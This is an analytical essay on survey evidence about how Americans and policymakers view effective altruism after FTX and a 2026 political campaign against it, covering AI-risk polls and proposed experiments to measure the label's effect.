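The evidence for an effect from FTX looks stronger. In 2025, people at the stringent level who had heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who had not. At the permissive level, the ratings were 4.5 and 5.5. Gaps that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time if the two groups felt the same. In 2024, nine people mentioned FTX when explaining effective altruism. All nine disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of the people with a negative view.

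People who have heard of FTX may differ from those who haven't in other ways, such as following business news more closely. The grading also affects the result, since anyone who mentioned the scandal counted as aware of effective altruism, even if they knew nothing else about the movement. FTX very probably hurt effective altruism's reputation among people who know of it, but these surveys cannot measure how much.

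Even at the top of both ranges, only 2% of American adults knew of effective altruism in early 2025 and 28% of those viewed it negatively, or about one adult in 180. Dislike of the movement can therefore have had very little effect on public opinion about AI that spring.

### The pollster's own ties

Rethink Priorities has close ties to the movement whose reputation it measures, and it runs the survey of the movement's members. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, its report on an April 2022 poll, mentions an earlier survey of students that Rethink Priorities ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Moore lists a fund that Rethink Priorities launched to collect donations for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The Pulse report gives the movement advice on outreach, noting that women and Black and Hispanic adults like its ideas more than average but have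 heard of it less.

These ties matter mainly because a sympathetic pollster can word questions in the movement's favor without noticing. They do not make the figures wrong, and a pollster trying to flatter its friends could have published the 12% and left out the invented phrase. Another pollster could check the results cheaply by repeating the survey with its own wording.

The wording mattered most when Pulse described effective altruism to people who had not heard of it. The description said that effective altruists use "reasoning and evidence" to find the best ways to do good, and gave comparing charities as an example. It mentioned AI only at the end, as one of the risks to the long-term future. In 2025, 57% of these people reacted positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively. A description that mentioned billionaires, FTX and Anthropic would surely have drawn a less positive reaction.

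| Positive about the description | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All who had not heard of effective altruism | 64% | 57% |
| Democrats | 73% | 67% |
| Republicans | 59% | 50% |

The 17-point gap between the parties in 2025 therefore measures reactions to a few sentences that people had just read, not opinions of the movement's record. It also appeared months before David Sacks complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The fall since 2024 came mostly from people moving to neutral, and negative reactions also fell slightly, from 9% to 7%. The second survey ran while the Trump administration was cutting foreign aid, which may have made charity for poor countries more partisan, though Pulse did not test that.

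Pulse ended more than a year before the attacks of September 2026, so it cannot show their effect. The only later figure on effective altruism itself seems to come from Singer, who cites an Economist article of 1 October 2026 and writes that the movement has majority support among people familiar with its tenets. He does not say how many people the pollster asked or how it decided who was familiar. If the pollster explained the tenets first, the result is much like the 57% in Pulse. If it counted only people who already knew them, the group may have been tiny, unless the attacks had made many more people aware of the movement.

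Singer contrasts this support with Trump's poor approval ratings. The comparison is unfair to Trump because the whole public rates him, but only a small part of it rates the movement.

A third Pulse survey with the same questions would help a lot. If the attacks had raised real awareness to 10%, a sample of 5,600 would include about 560 informed people, enough to compare Democrats with Republicans.

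### Polls on AI in September and October 2026

Americans were already worried about AI when the campaign began. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that respondents were split on whether the country should slow down to reduce that danger and risk falling behind.

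*民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gave more detail. It reported that 17% of respondents thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small one and 7% none. If making AI safer meant falling behind other countries, 43% would accept that, while 37% would take the risk to lead. Forty-eight percent supported a pause in building more advanced systems, and 31% wanted development to continue. Sputnik has political reasons to dwell on American anxieties, but its first two figures add up to Politico's 63%.

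Other polls found similar worry. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The ten-point difference from the poll two weeks earlier does not show a rise in worry, because Quinnipiac asked about concern, which is easier to admit to than a belief in a moderate risk of destruction. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

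In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), the Associated Press reported that eight in ten also wanted AI kept under human control. Most voters wanted new regulations, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that people wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, and were hopeful about scientific advances.

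Much of the public therefore agrees with EA-linked groups about safety rules, probably without knowing who those groups are. It is unclear whether people would trust these groups if they knew about them. The Associated Press poll found little public confidence in either political party to manage AI, so effective altruists would not be the only group facing distrust.

### Why rising concern does not settle the matter

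Forlini suggests that the campaign may have misfired, because hostility to AI seems to have grown since it started, and cites the 63% as evidence. But a single poll cannot show a rise, and some people answered this one before there was much of a campaign to react to. Politico's pollster, Public First (unrelated to the campaign network of the same name), surveyed people online from 13 to 15 September. Trump called the danger a hoax on the 14th, and Scribner dates the leading officials' attacks on effective altruism to the same week.

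Other news could have raised concern at the time. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) presents the result as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". Sputnik mentions two Anthropic employees who put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. Hacking by AI agents had also been in the news since July.

Even a clear rise after 14 September would fit any verdict on the campaign. The table uses invented figures.

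| | Campaign reassured people | Campaign did nothing | Campaign backfired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned before | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Change due to other news | +15 | +10 | +5 |
| Change due to the campaign | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Concerned afterwards | 65% | 65% | 65% |

A pollster would see a rise from 55% to 65% in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to estimate how much other news alone would have changed the figure.

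One way to look for the campaign's effect on public opinion is to compare voters by party, since Republicans are more likely to take their view from Trump. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This gap alone doesn't show that the campaign kept Republicans from worrying more.

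But liberals and conservatives were already moving apart before the campaign. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI might end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. The campaign was only a week old, so it is unlikely to have caused most of that gap. Concern about China is another possible explanation, since Politico found that Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep America's lead. A better test would be to ask the same question several times before and after 14 September and check whether Republicans' answers departed from their earlier trend.

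### What policymakers think

No one appears to have published a survey of legislators, their staff or officials about effective altruism. A reader of the 2024 Pulse results told the survey team that people in technology and policy were the ones worth asking. The team agreed that such surveys would be valuable, but said they would have to be separate projects and would need funding.

Awareness of effective altruism in government is almost certainly far above 1 or 2%. The team's earlier work suggested that awareness might average more than 10% at elite American universities, where many congressional staff studied. The movement's reputation therefore probably matters much more in Washington than in the country as a whole, but nobody has measured it there.

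The remaining evidence is public statements, and it is mixed. The Pentagon's Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael attacked effective altruism by name. The week their attacks began, Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, said the country needed to "pump the brakes" on AI until it had rules, with mandatory safeguards and a system of testing. Common Dreams printed his remarks in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Van Hollen was evidently not afraid of sounding like an effective altruist, but his party's voters worry most about AI, so his remarks are weaker evidence that the attacks failed than the same remarks from a Republican would be.

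Public statements also show only what politicians want voters to hear. A committee aide can drop an EA-linked expert from a witness list without leaving a record of the reason. Researchers could look for such decisions by comparing how often EA-linked experts testified before and after September 2026 with the same figures for experts on the same subjects without those ties. If only the EA-linked experts testified less often afterward, the EA label would be a likely cause.

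Forlini reports a worry that the attacks could destroy the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules. A Republican who likes a testing rule might vote against it once colleagues call it an effective altruist idea. No such vote has come to light, but one would be hard to identify because the member would probably give a different reason.

The survey team argued that even influential people who support effective altruism may find it hard to act against broad public opposition. By the same logic, officials who dislike the movement may find it hard to resist rules that most voters want. A legislator can defend a vote for independent standards by citing the 86% support for them, regardless of who funded the research behind them.

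### What people in AI safety do with the label

The evidence that this criticism has affected people who work on AI safety is mostly anecdotal. Anthropic's leaders have disclaimed the effective altruist label, and two days before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the company's executives discussed distancing it from the movement. Pirate Wires claims that many others dropped the label after FTX collapsed, but gives no count.

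People inside the movement describe the same pressure. The Pulse team recalls much discussion after FTX collapsed about whether the brand was so toxic that members should abandon it. A November 2024 thread on the movement's forum was titled "Can I put EA on my resume?" Olvera writes that much of the movement isn't speaking up while the administration and the press single it out. If that is right, the attacks could make the movement look more extreme than it is, because people with moderate views have gone quiet and reporters hear mainly from those who expect a catastrophe.

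Researchers can stop calling themselves effective altruists without harming AI safety. They can go on testing models as before, and may find it easier to work with people who dislike the movement. But they do harm if they also hide a grant or former employer that listeners would want to know about.

Some of the movement's leaders are more optimistic. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can told AFP that the movement gets noticed because it has become large enough to influence the world. Zachary Robinson cites attendance at the New York conference as evidence that the movement is growing again, but the report eNCA republished gives no figures. Attendance also doesn't show how many people have left the movement, and it depends partly on how many places the organisers offer. Some people may have come because of the attacks, out of curiosity or loyalty.

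Robinson's account and the anecdotes can both be true. Students who care about malaria may join the movement while AI policy advisers delete it from their biographies. To measure how common such deletions are, a researcher could use archived websites to find every AI safety group that mentioned effective altruism in early 2022 and check how many still did in 2023 and 2026.

People might not admit to hiding their ties to effective altruism, even in an anonymous survey. Social scientists use list experiments for such questions. Half of the participants see three harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same three and a fourth, such as "I have avoided mentioning my ties to effective altruism at work." If the first half averages 1.5 true statements and the second half 1.8, about 30% of the second half have probably avoided mentioning their ties, though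 no individual has had to admit it. The method needs several hundred participants to give even a rough estimate, and that many would be hard to recruit from a small field.

### How to test the label itself

No one appears to have published an experiment in which some people learn that effective altruists are behind an AI policy and others do not. Hoes and Gilardi used a similar method when they varied the headlines that people read about AI. An experiment on the label could work as follows:

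1. Choose a policy that divides people, such as the pause that 48% supported in the Politico poll. Independent safety standards would be a poor choice, because opinion on them is so one-sided.
2. Show everyone the same short proposal, but vary the sponsor at random. One group reads that it comes from a nonprofit, a second that effective altruists fund the nonprofit, and a third that a technology company does. A fourth group reads the effective altruist version with a sentence about Bankman-Fried, and a fifth reads it with a sentence about the Trump administration's criticism.
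3. Ask whether people support the proposal, and then whether they trust the sponsor.
4. Ask them at the very end to explain effective altruism in their own words. Asking earlier would draw attention to the label.

The extra sentences matter because so few people know the term. "Altruism" is a pleasant word, so the label might make a proposal more attractive to someone who has never heard of the movement. The sentence about Bankman-Fried would show how people's views of the proposal change when they learn of the scandal. The sentence about the administration would show whether its dislike of the sponsor is enough to turn Republicans against the proposal and Democrats towards it.

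The researchers would need about 1,550 people in each group, or about 7,750 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 48% to 43%. That is more than Pulse surveyed, but a large pollster could easily survey that many. Rethink Priorities could run the study, although a pollster without ties to the movement or to AI companies would convince more people.

Policymakers are harder to test because there are few of them. The United States has about 7,400 state legislators. If 600 agreed to take part, researchers could compare two groups of 300. They would reliably detect the label's effect only if it moved support by at least about 11 percentage points, and a smaller effect could still decide a close vote.
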